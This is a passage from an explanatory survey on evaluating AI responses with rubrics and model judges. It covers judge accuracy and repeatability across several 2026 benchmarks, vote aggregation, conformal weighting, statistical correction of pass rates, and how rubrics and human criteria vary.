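The simulated customers' average success rate is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. It happens to be almost the same as the rate for the first group of Americans, and is more than ten points higher than the rate for the second. Among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, only 33.4% of tasks succeeded, but that group had 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

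The last column gives the average size of the difference at each level of difficulty, and it probably exaggerates how poorly the simulation works. A task that failed five times out of five might have succeeded on a sixth try with the same simulated customer, so some of the Americans' 30.8% success rate on these tasks may reflect luck in the original runs. Such luck can't explain the difference between the two American groups, because both drew on the same pool of tasks. That difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. However, they recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so the study can't isolate the effect of dialect.

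The simulated customers also used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for real customers, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with real ones. Real customers more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it. A developer who tests only with simulated customers will learn less about how an agent copes with such mistakes.

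Even the choice of model to play the customer affects an agent's success rate. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customers no persona, removing cues about identity and behaviour from their instructions. They show that a model without a persona is not a neutral stand-in for everyone, but they don't test whether adding one would help. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite did reduce the gap for some of the worst-represented groups. But they cite earlier work by Sun and others, and by Durmus and others, in which giving a model a demographic description to make it imitate a group often failed to bring its answers consistently closer to the group's or relied on harmful stereotypes.

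None of the persona-based evaluations above reports comparing each persona's verdicts with those of the people it represents, which would be the most direct test. For the dinner request, beginners and experienced cooks could rate the same responses for themselves. A judge with the beginner's profile should predict the beginners' ratings better than a judge with no profile. It should also predict them better than a judge with the experienced cook's profile, since otherwise any detailed profile might have worked as well. The responses should include some that the two groups rate differently, such as the recipe with the roux, because a judge could predict the ratings of dinners that everyone likes without distinguishing beginners from experienced cooks.

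## How consistent model judges are, and how their errors can be reduced

Suppose a model judge reads the chickpea curry from the dinner example and marks it as free of peanuts. An evaluator can ask four things about that verdict:

- Is it right?
- Would the same judge give it again?
- Would it survive a change in the wording or layout of the question?
- Would a different judge give it?

A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a program that is meant to check dishes for peanuts but approves every dish would give the same verdict each time, regardless of wording, but would fail to flag any dish that contained them.

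### Is the verdict right?

To test this, researchers compare judges' verdicts with labels that people have checked. *IF-RewardBench* does so for 842 instructions: 393 single requests, 202 longer conversations and 247 prompts with standing instructions from a developer. Sixteen models wrote the 6,011 responses. A separate group of people also graded them, to provide a human baseline:

| Grader | F1 on met constraints | F1 on unmet constraints | Ranking correlation |
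|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Most of the judges look alike in the first column. About three quarters of the constraints are met, so a grader that marked every one as met would score roughly 0.85, the same as Qwen3-32B. The judges' differences show up on unmet constraints and in the last column, which measures how well a judge's scores rank several responses to the same instruction. In this ranking, one response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more.

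The judges did best on constraints about numbers and format, and worst on those about style and social situation. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because those responses differ less from each other. An evaluator who checks a judge on a weak model's responses may therefore overestimate how well it will grade a strong model's.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on much longer material. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with one output, one criterion and a human label. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases (about 7,100 tokens on average) and the record of a coding agent's session in the other 843 (about 49,400 tokens).

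The judges' scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a judge recognises as met and the share of unmet criteria it recognises as unmet. Random guessing scores 50, and so does marking everything as met. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7 and people scored 94.5. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 and people scored 90.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.6 on the reports, barely better than random guessing.

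The best judges roughly matched people here, but fell well short in IF-RewardBench. Better models probably explain part of the difference, and the criteria another part, since Peng and colleagues removed those that were ambiguous or depended on personal preference. Their results therefore support using model judges to check whether a report cites a source for each figure, but provide little evidence about how well judges can assess whether its tone is friendly.

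Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of mistake. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 was too strict with coding sessions and too lenient with reports, so evaluators can't assume that a judge that is strict on one kind of task will be strict on others.

They also tested giving a judge several criteria in one call. This made little difference on the reports, but on the coding sessions every judge lost accuracy once a call included four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Wen and colleagues had found that reasoning models did slightly better when given the whole list at once, but the judges in that study didn't have to search a 49,000-token record for the evidence on each criterion.

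### Does the verdict repeat?

Lee and colleagues measured repeatability on the 141 instructions and 653 constraints in MCJudgeBench. Each judge labelled every constraint "yes", "partial" or "no" five times, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at 0 a model gives nearly the same output every time.

Their inconsistency rate is the share of constraints on which the five verdicts are not all the same:

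inconsistency rate = Σᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the number of constraints in instruction i, and uᵢⱼ is 0 if all five verdicts on constraint j match and 1 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues then set the temperature to 0 and made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. They put the constraints in a different order, formatted them differently or rearranged the sections of the judge's prompt. Separately, they paraphrased or reorganised the response, and people confirmed that it still met and failed the same constraints. The last three columns show how often verdicts changed:

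| Judge | Correct | Over five runs | With prompt layout | With response wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 84.8% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 82.8% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 85.8% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 80.9% | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
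| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The "Correct" column is misleading on its own, since always answering "yes" would score 85.0%. On F1 averaged over the three labels, that strategy would score only about 0.31. The judges did far better, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.64 and Llama 0.44. They had the most trouble with the "partial" label, and most of them marked "partial" cases as "yes" more often than they labelled them correctly.

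Reasoning made Haiku somewhat more accurate but almost five times as likely to change its verdict, while it made Sonnet slightly more stable. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact setting they plan to use. Without reasoning, any two of Haiku's five runs disagreed on only about 1.6% of constraints on average, but changing the layout altered 5.7% of its verdicts, so repeating the same prompt isn't a sufficient test.

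The layout changes didn't consistently make the verdicts worse. Of the verdicts whose correctness changed, usually 40% to 60% went from right to wrong, and the rest went from wrong to right. This looks more like noise on borderline constraints than evidence that one layout is best.

The five-run figures aren't comparable with results from a different number of runs, because more runs give more chances for a disagreement. If a judge answers "no" to a constraint 10% of the time and "yes" otherwise, two verdicts will differ 18% of the time, but five will include a disagreement 41% of the time. Lee and colleagues also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which doesn't grow with the number of runs. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, it was 7.4%, about half the five-run figure.

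### Why repeatability varies

Verdicts were far steadier in a test by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software projects five times, and its verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of 510 items. Several differences from MCJudgeBench could explain this:

- **The labels.** SWE Atlas uses only yes and no. Adding "partial" creates a second boundary for a borderline case to cross.
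- **The criteria.** Each one checks a single thing and makes sense without the others. Three experts reviewed them, and the researchers dropped any that at least two found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.
- **The number of criteria per call.** SWE Atlas grades each criterion independently, while MCJudgeBench asks for verdicts on the whole list.
- **The judge.** Opus 4.5 is a much larger model than most of those in the table. Even with three labels, though, Haiku without reasoning was unanimous on 97.1% of constraints.
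- **The sample.** Thirty answers of one technical kind may simply be easy to grade consistently.

Raghavendra and colleagues credit the design of their criteria for the close agreement between different judges, and that design may well explain the repeatability too. But the two studies differ in too many ways for either to show how much each factor contributes. One could test this directly by having one judge grade the same responses twice, first with two labels and then with three.

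*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, takes the idea of a self-contained criterion further. Its judge sees the response and one criterion, but not the user's request, and grades each pair three times. The judge couldn't answer "Do the dishes suit the user's diet?", so the criterion's author has to write something like "Is every dish free of meat, fish and animal rennet?" Writing criteria this way should make verdicts more repeatable, but the judge can't notice when a criterion misrepresents the request.

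### Stable but wrong

A very repeatable judge can still be a bad one, as Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, demonstrated with two small models that run on a local computer. A version of GPT-2 answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored them three times with a written rubric:

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
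|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overrating, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama was more repeatable than the other model but less accurate. Disagreement among the people can't explain the poor match, because the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967.

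These are old, small judges that gave scores out of 100 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, so their scores are weak evidence of how a frontier model with a good rubric would perform. Still, setting the temperature to 0 can make almost any judge repeatable, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Changing the judge

*ComplexIF* shows what happens to a benchmark's scores when the judge changes. It tests instruction following over several turns and has two parts:

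| | Program-checked part | Rubric part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,245 | 1,471 |
| Requirements per task | 1 to 3 | 1 to 20, with a median of 6 |
| User turns | 4 to 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Source of the requirements | IFBench | New criteria modelled on AdvancedIF's |
| Grader | Programs | Programs for 2,044 criteria, model judges for 7,959 |
| Individual requirements met, on average | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Best model's share of tasks passed | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

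To make a program-checked task, a language model reduces a request from an earlier benchmark to its topic. A model playing the user then plans a conversation about that topic, with constraints placed in different turns. A strong model plays the assistant, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one of that model's eight attempts at the final response meets every constraint. In the rubric part, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and also writes the user's turns and the criteria. In both parts, the tested model writes only the final response and passes only if it meets every requirement.

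No model ranks first on both the rubric part and the program-checked part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third of 14 on the rubric part and sixth on the program-checked one. The two rankings are still similar, with a correlation of 0.92, so the parts overlap a good deal in what they measure.

The difficulty comes mainly from having to meet several constraints at once. On the program-checked part, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, although the share of individual constraints they met hardly changed. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference between four and ten turns. (Canaverde and colleagues found large drops over 50 turns.)

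For the rubric part, three judges graded identical responses from all 14 models. These are the shares of tasks passed by five of them, with the average for all 14:

| Model tested | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
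| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| Average of 14 | 68.1% | 61.2% | 64.3% |

A model's score varied by 5.0 to 8.7 points depending on the judge. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97 between judges, although models with close scores sometimes swapped places.

Comparing models' scores is therefore fairly safe when they come from the same judge, but quite unsafe when they come from different ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all three judges. But if one company published Sonnet's score with Opus as the judge (76.8%) and another published Opus's score with GPT-5.5 as the judge (73.3%), Sonnet would appear to be the better model.

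Judges can also produce stable rankings while disagreeing a lot about individual criteria. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of the criteria they were given, but each judge passed about 90% of criteria, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64. These disagreements tend to average out over thousands of criteria, but they matter more to a developer who reads the failures to decide what to fix. Judges agreed more in SWE Atlas, where kappa was 0.74 to 0.84.

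Claude Opus 4.6's first place on the rubric part deserves some suspicion, because Opus also wrote the tasks and was one of the judges, and the tasks were selected based on its own attempts. Its judging doesn't explain the ranking, since it also comes first under the other two judges. But its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 6.0 points under its own judging to 1.6 under GPT-5.5. The task selection could easily account for those 1.6 points, because Opus had solved every remaining task at least once in eight attempts, and Gemini had no such advantage.

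### How small errors add up

ComplexIF's rule that a response must meet every criterion magnifies small differences between judges. If a task has seven independent criteria and a judge passes each one 95% of the time, it will pass 70% of the responses. A slightly stricter judge that passes each criterion 94% of the time will pass only 65%.

A judge's errors compound in the same way. The dinner rubric has eight criteria. If a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). To get all eight right 95% of the time, it would have to be right on 99.4% of criteria.

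In practice, a judge's errors probably aren't independent. For instance, a judge that overlooks the chickpeas may misjudge both the cooking time and the shopping. When errors cluster, more responses are judged without any errors, so 66% is probably somewhat too low for a judge with that accuracy.

### Voting

The simplest way to reduce a judge's errors is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Voting reinforces the answer the judge gives most often, so it helps only when that answer is right. If the judge is right about a criterion on 90% of runs, a majority of five will be right 99% of the time, but if it is right on only 40% of runs, the majority will be right 32% of the time.

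Voting has limited benefit for a stable judge, because it can't change a verdict that is the same every time. In MCJudgeBench, Haiku without reasoning gave five identical verdicts on 97% of constraints. Its verdicts differed from the human labels on about 18% of constraints, so voting couldn't have corrected most of its errors.

Combining several votes from a model judge has brought modest gains, which level off after a few votes. In IF-RewardBench, five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking correlation from 0.42 to 0.48, and nine votes did no better. Qwen3-32B gained about 0.01. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and that it was larger on coding sessions than on reports.

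Combining different judges may work better than running one judge repeatedly. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on average their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. A majority vote can therefore often correct one judge's mistake. ComplexIF instead averages its three judges' scores, which makes the result depend less on any one judge's strictness but leaves the individual verdicts as noisy as before.

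### Reworded prompts and conformal weights

A judge's yes or no gives no hint of how close the decision was. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, estimate this by rewording the question. If a judge changes its answer when only the wording changes, its verdict should count for less. They turn the answers into weights with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases whose correct answers are known:

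1. The judge grades a criterion with six versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, at temperature 0. Call the share of "yes" answers v.
2. The judge does the same for about 2,000 criteria that already have labels. Each gets an error score s, the distance between v and the correct answer (1 for met, 0 for unmet). A score of 0 means that all six answers were right, and 1 means that all six were wrong.
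3. For a new criterion, the majority answer becomes the verdict, and d is the distance between v and that verdict.
4. The weight of the verdict is the share of labelled cases with an error score at least as large as d, with the new case counted too:

weight = (1 + number of labelled cases with s ≥ d) / (number of labelled cases + 1)

Suppose there are 1,999 labelled cases, of which 600 have an error score of at least 1/6 and 200 have a score of at least 1/2. If the six answers to a new criterion are unanimous, d is 0, every labelled case has an error score of at least d, and the weight is 1. If the answers split five to one, d is 1/6 and the weight is 601/2,000, or about 0.30. If they split evenly, d is 1/2 and the weight is about 0.10. The response's score is the weighted average of its verdicts.

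Pan and colleagues tested how often the resulting scores were higher for the response that people preferred. Across three judges and five benchmarks, accuracy was 1.5 to 13.4 points higher than with equal weights. Taking the majority of the six answers but keeping equal weights changed accuracy by between −0.2 and 5.7 points, so most of the gain came from the weights. *From Structure to Validity* had found no consistent benefit from weighting, but it didn't adjust the weights to the judge's certainty about each verdict.

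The weights don't make up for a poor rubric. On RubricBench, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, they raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2% with human-written rubrics. With model-written rubrics, accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.5%, which is hardly better than guessing.

The method's guarantee also covers only correct verdicts. If the labelled cases resemble the new ones, the chance that a verdict is both correct and has a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. But when all six answers are wrong in the same way, the verdict gets the maximum weight of 1, so the method doesn't protect against a judge that is stable but wrong.

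Weighting verdicts by certainty can also give too little weight to important criteria. If a judge can't decide whether a curry paste contains peanuts, its verdict on the peanuts might get a weight of 0.1 while its confident verdict on the bulleted list gets 1, even though an allergic user most needs the peanut verdict to be right. For an essential criterion, it would be safer to ask a person when the six answers disagree.

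### Correcting a pass rate

An evaluator who only wants to know the share of criteria that a model meets can correct the total without correcting individual verdicts. This requires comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels to find the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met (a) and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet (b). Balanced accuracy is the average of a and b.

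If the true share of met criteria is p, the share that the judge marks as met is

q = a · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)

The first part counts met criteria that the judge recognises, and the second counts unmet ones that it passes by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose a judge marks 70% of criteria as met, and is known to mark 95% of met criteria and 80% of unmet ones correctly. The corrected share is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. As a check, if 200 of 300 criteria are met, the judge marks 190 of those 200 as met, along with 20 of the 100 unmet ones, which gives 210 out of 300, or 70%.

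The same judge would underrate a very good model. It would report 87.5% for a model whose true share is 90%, and 65% for one whose true share is 60%. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 22.5. This is one way a change of judge can shift every score without changing the ranking. ComplexIF describes something similar in GPT-OSS 120B, which scored weak models higher and strong models lower than the other two judges did on average.

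The correction also makes the result less certain, because a and b are themselves estimates. If n is the number of criteria graded, and the evaluator estimated a from m₁ met criteria and b from m₀ unmet ones, the standard error of p is approximately

√[ q(1 − q)/n + p² · a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · b(1 − b)/m₀ ] / (a + b − 1)

With 1,000 graded criteria, the uncorrected 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points either way. If the evaluator checked the judge on 100 met and 100 unmet criteria, the corrected 66.7% has a margin of about 6.4 points. With only 20 unmet criteria in the check, the margin grows to about 9.5 points. Most criteria in these benchmarks are met, so a random sample may contain few unmet ones, and it's worth looking for more. The true margins are probably wider, because the formula treats criteria from the same response as independent.

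The correction works only if a and b are the same for the new responses as for the labelled sample. The results in IF-RewardBench and RuVerBench suggest that they often won't be, since judges did worse on stronger models' responses and could be strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. A mismatch sometimes produces an impossible result, such as the corrected share of 102.7% that the formula would give if the judge in the example marked 97% of criteria as met. More often it produces a believable but wrong number, so the labelled sample should come from the same kind of task and include responses from each model being compared.

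An evaluator also can't calculate a corrected all-or-nothing score from a corrected share of criteria met. That would require measuring how often the judge is right about whole responses.

### What a report must state

Another researcher can repeat a model-judged evaluation only if its report states:

- **The judge's exact version.** Raghavendra and colleagues recommend fixing it and comparing models only under the same one.
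- **The full prompt,** including how many criteria each call contains, in what order, and whether the judge sees the user's request.
- **The settings,** such as temperature, reasoning effort and the limit on output length. Some are outside the evaluator's control. ComplexIF notes that GPT-5.5 accepts no temperature setting, so it used the default for that judge and 0 for the other two.
- **The number of runs** and the rule for combining them.
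- **The treatment of unreadable answers.** In MCJudgeBench, changes to the prompt's layout altered 10.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts, or 27.6% if answers that the program couldn't read count as changes. ComplexIF counts every judged criterion in such a case as failed, and reports how rarely this happened.
- **The check against people,** with separate results for met and unmet criteria and the number of each.

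It also helps to publish the responses, the rubrics and every individual verdict. The company that provides the judge may change or withdraw it within a year, and then nobody can rerun the evaluation as described. With the published responses and verdicts, other researchers can still look for mistakes, try a different rule for combining verdicts or compare a newer judge with the old one.

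## When people and rubrics disagree

Even if a judge answered every question correctly, its scores would depend on which questions the rubric's author chose to ask. For the dinner request, one author might ask whether an ordinary supermarket sells every ingredient, and another whether the leftovers would keep for lunch. A response that needs fresh curry leaves could get full marks on the second rubric but not on the first. An author may also change the criteria after reading some responses, and two graders may interpret the same criterion differently.

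### Three rubrics for the same task

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a score depends on the rubric. The method grades a patch (a proposed change to a software project's code) without running it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explores the project and writes a rubric of about ten yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 then reads the patch and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, from 0 to 1.

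The researchers had Claude write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, independently and from the same instructions. They chose four patches per task and had GPT-5.4 grade each one five times under each rubric. The second row of the table uses Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

| | Same rubric, judged again | Different rubric |
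|---|---|---|
| Spread of a patch's score (standard deviation) | 0.0200 | 0.0814 |
| Agreement on the order of the four patches (τ) | 0.96 | 0.73 to 0.75 |
| Tasks with the four patches in exactly the same order | 63 of 100 | 33 to 37 of 100 |

The spread between rubrics was about four times as large as the spread between repeated judgements. The three sets of rubrics had almost the same average length and divided their weight among four broad topics in almost the same way, so the difference came from the particular criteria.

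On a larger set of 1,451 patches for the same tasks, changing the rubric moved a patch's score by 0.11 on average, so a patch that scores 0.75 under one rubric might easily score 0.64 or 0.86 under another. An evaluator who grades the patch five times under one rubric will see similar scores and may wrongly conclude that the result is precise to within a few hundredths.

Averages over many tasks are much more reliable than scores on single tasks. Gerek and colleagues found that a patch that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them in 84%, 84% and 82% of comparisons under the three sets of rubrics. If the differences between rubrics are independent from task to task, averaging over 100 tasks reduces a spread of 0.08 to about 0.008. When a single task matters a lot, averaging over three rubrics reduces the spread to about 0.05.

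Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the rubrics share, though. One model wrote them all, so they probably share some, and nobody reviewed them. Rubrics written by different people might vary more than these did, and rubrics corrected by experts might vary less. Some criteria look doubtful, because the fixes that the projects' own developers had accepted scored only 0.81 on average, and only 59 out of 500 met every criterion. Gerek and colleagues couldn't tell how often a criterion was unmet because it was unnecessary, because the fix was flawed or because the verdict was mistaken.

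### Criteria from the people concerned

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, took their criteria from people who know the subject. Their rubrics were for grading images, but they were lists of yes-or-no questions like those used to grade written responses.

The researchers held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind and partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects from its own culture. The participants considered AI-generated pictures and real photographs of each object, with written descriptions for those who couldn't see them. They explained which ones they would show to the public, then listed what a good picture needs. The researchers turned these comments into five to ten criteria per object, and a picture had to meet all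 of them to pass.

Participants had knowledge that was missing from GPT-4o's rubrics. Its rubric for a guide cane, a mobility aid for blind people, required a red band near the bottom. Participants explained that red tape often signals that the user is both deaf and blind, so most guide canes shouldn't need it. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a screen, which is of little use to a blind person.

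Two of the researchers then applied each rubric to 50 new AI-generated pictures. One had run the workshops for that object, and the other hadn't met the participants.

| Object | Pictures the first grader passed | Agreement between the two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi, a board game | 18% | 92% |
| Mridangam, a drum | 10% | 94% |
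| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam, a racing boat | 0% | 100% |

The perfect agreement on the boat means little, because both graders failed every picture. For the guide cane, if the second grader also passed 40% of the pictures, chance alone would produce 52% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.25.

Some of the disagreement about the cane came from the criterion "The body must have sections that are a white color." The person who wrote it meant that one white section was enough, but the other grader read the plural as requiring at least two. Changing the criterion to "The body must have at least one white section" would fix this.

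Another criterion was that the saree must not have "heavy embellishments". One grader, who had led the workshop, remembered that participants were happy with a decorated gold border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The other grader allowed no embellishment at all. They agreed on this criterion for only 58% of the pictures, although their final verdicts on the saree matched 94% of the time. A picture had to meet every criterion to pass, and most failed on something else, so the disagreement rarely changed the verdict. If image models improve until embellishment is the only remaining problem, the two graders will disagree more often about which pictures pass.

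### Which edits bring a judge closer to people

The workshop leader had heard examples that the written rubric left out, so adding examples might help other graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other edits on two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. It used existing human grades for school essays and for 250 responses from InFoBench, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Only the models saw the edited rubrics, so the experiment shows which edits make a model's grades agree more with human grades, but not whether the edits would help people agree with each other.

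These are the values of τ between each judge and the human graders, for word choice in one set of essays and for the InFoBench questions:

| Rubric given to the judge | Essays, GPT-4o | Essays, Llama | InFoBench, GPT-4o | InFoBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 0.439 | 0.527 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| One criterion per call | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| One per call, with examples and any context | 0.554 | 0.507 | 0.471 | 0.426 |

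On InFoBench, grading the questions one at a time accounted for nearly all of the difference. When the judges answered them together, they tended strongly to answer "yes". This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that models without step-by-step reasoning do better with one constraint at a time.

Examples and context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria tested, but they had mixed effects on Llama and made almost no difference on InFoBench. The example essays answered the same assignment as the essay being graded, whereas the InFoBench examples came from other instructions and questions. Evaluators who add examples should therefore take them from the same task and check that they help the model they use as a judge.

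Agreement among the people mattered more than most of the edits. On responses that all three InFoBench experts gave the same overall score from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's τ with their average was 0.792. It fell to 0.559 where only two agreed and to 0.220 where all three differed. On the essays, agreement among the people made a significant difference for only one of the three assignments.

Part of the drop on InFoBench comes from averaging the scores. When three experts each give a response a different whole-number score from 1 to 5, the average always falls between 2 and 4, so the responses that divided them have similar averages and are harder to rank. But there is also little human standard for a judge to match when the experts disagree this much. An evaluator who finds that a judge agrees poorly with people should look separately at the responses on which the people agreed. If the judge does well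 on those, a better judge or prompt probably won't help much with the rest.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they want before they start grading, though all these comparisons assume they do. They named the resulting changes in people's criteria "criteria drift".

In one study, nine people who build products with language models used EvalGen, a tool for making automatic checks. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It then writes several programs or judge prompts for each criterion while the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and it keeps the version that best matches those marks. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was prompted to find up to three well-known people, companies or other named things in each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants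 had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud.

Their criteria drifted in two ways, and the researchers saw each of them in five of the nine participants:

- **They added criteria.** A new kind of bad output made them want a check that they hadn't thought of before.
- **They reinterpreted criteria they already had.** Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

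Evaluators therefore need criteria to grade outputs, but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. The two participants who graded first still refined their criteria afterwards. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, only to be consistent with earlier marks. This made the marks look more consistent than the participant's opinion was.

The two kinds of drift deserve different treatment. A new criterion usually means the evaluator has learned something, as when a dietitian in Szymanski and colleagues' study read a harmful recommendation and added a rule against it. A looser criterion is harder to interpret. The rule "Every item must be a proper noun" may have been needlessly strict, or the participants may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 could manage. One way to tell is to ask whether the person who will use the list would accept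 an item that isn't a proper noun, regardless of how often the model produces one.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that evaluators' criteria would settle with more time, because evaluators changed their criteria in response to the outputs they saw, and new outputs keep arriving. They compare evaluators to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases come in. This is plausible, but a study of nine people working on one task for 40 minutes can't establish it. Criteria for a narrow task may well settle after a few hundred outputs.

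An evaluator can revise the rubric while grading one set of responses, regrading the earlier ones whenever a criterion changes, then freeze the rubric and use it on responses that nobody has read yet. If the aim is to compare models, the first set should include responses from all of them. Otherwise the rubric will cover the faults of the model the evaluator read and miss those of the others.

### Tools for revising a rubric

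Some newer tools are designed to let users revise the rubric. In *iRULER*, a tool by Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), a user writes a rubric with several quality levels for each criterion. GPT-4.1 then grades it against a "rubric of rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels are clearly distinct, and whether the language is descriptive. The user can ask why the rubric got its score, why it didn't get a higher one, and how to improve it. The user then applies the rubric to a piece of writing, gets the same kinds of explanation about the writing, and can edit the rubric if a score seems wrong.

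Bai and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 48 people revised essays, and in the second, 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. Both experiments compared iRULER with ordinary written feedback from a language model and with a graded rubric that gave no explanations. iRULER improved essay and rubric scores the most, and participants found it the most helpful. In the third experiment, six people wrote, used and revised a rubric with iRULER, with no other tool for comparison.

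The essay result is better supported than the rubric result. A model judge scored the essays, and its scores matched well with those of two English tutors. The researchers didn't check the model's rubric scores against people's in this way. The rubric result is also partly circular, because iRULER coaches people to meet the rubric of rubrics and a model then scores their rubrics against it. A high score also doesn't show that two people would grade the same way with the finished rubric. Johnson and colleagues' test, in which someone who didn't help write the rubric applies it, would be a good addition.

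In Attune, which Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who's Keeping Score?*, a language model compares the texts to be graded in pairs, gives them consistent scores, and only then works out criteria and rules that explain the scores. The user can edit the rules or correct individual scores. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4.1 gives two injured patients the maximum severity of 4, although clinicians gave one of them a 2. With Attune, a clinician could find the rule responsible for the score and change it.

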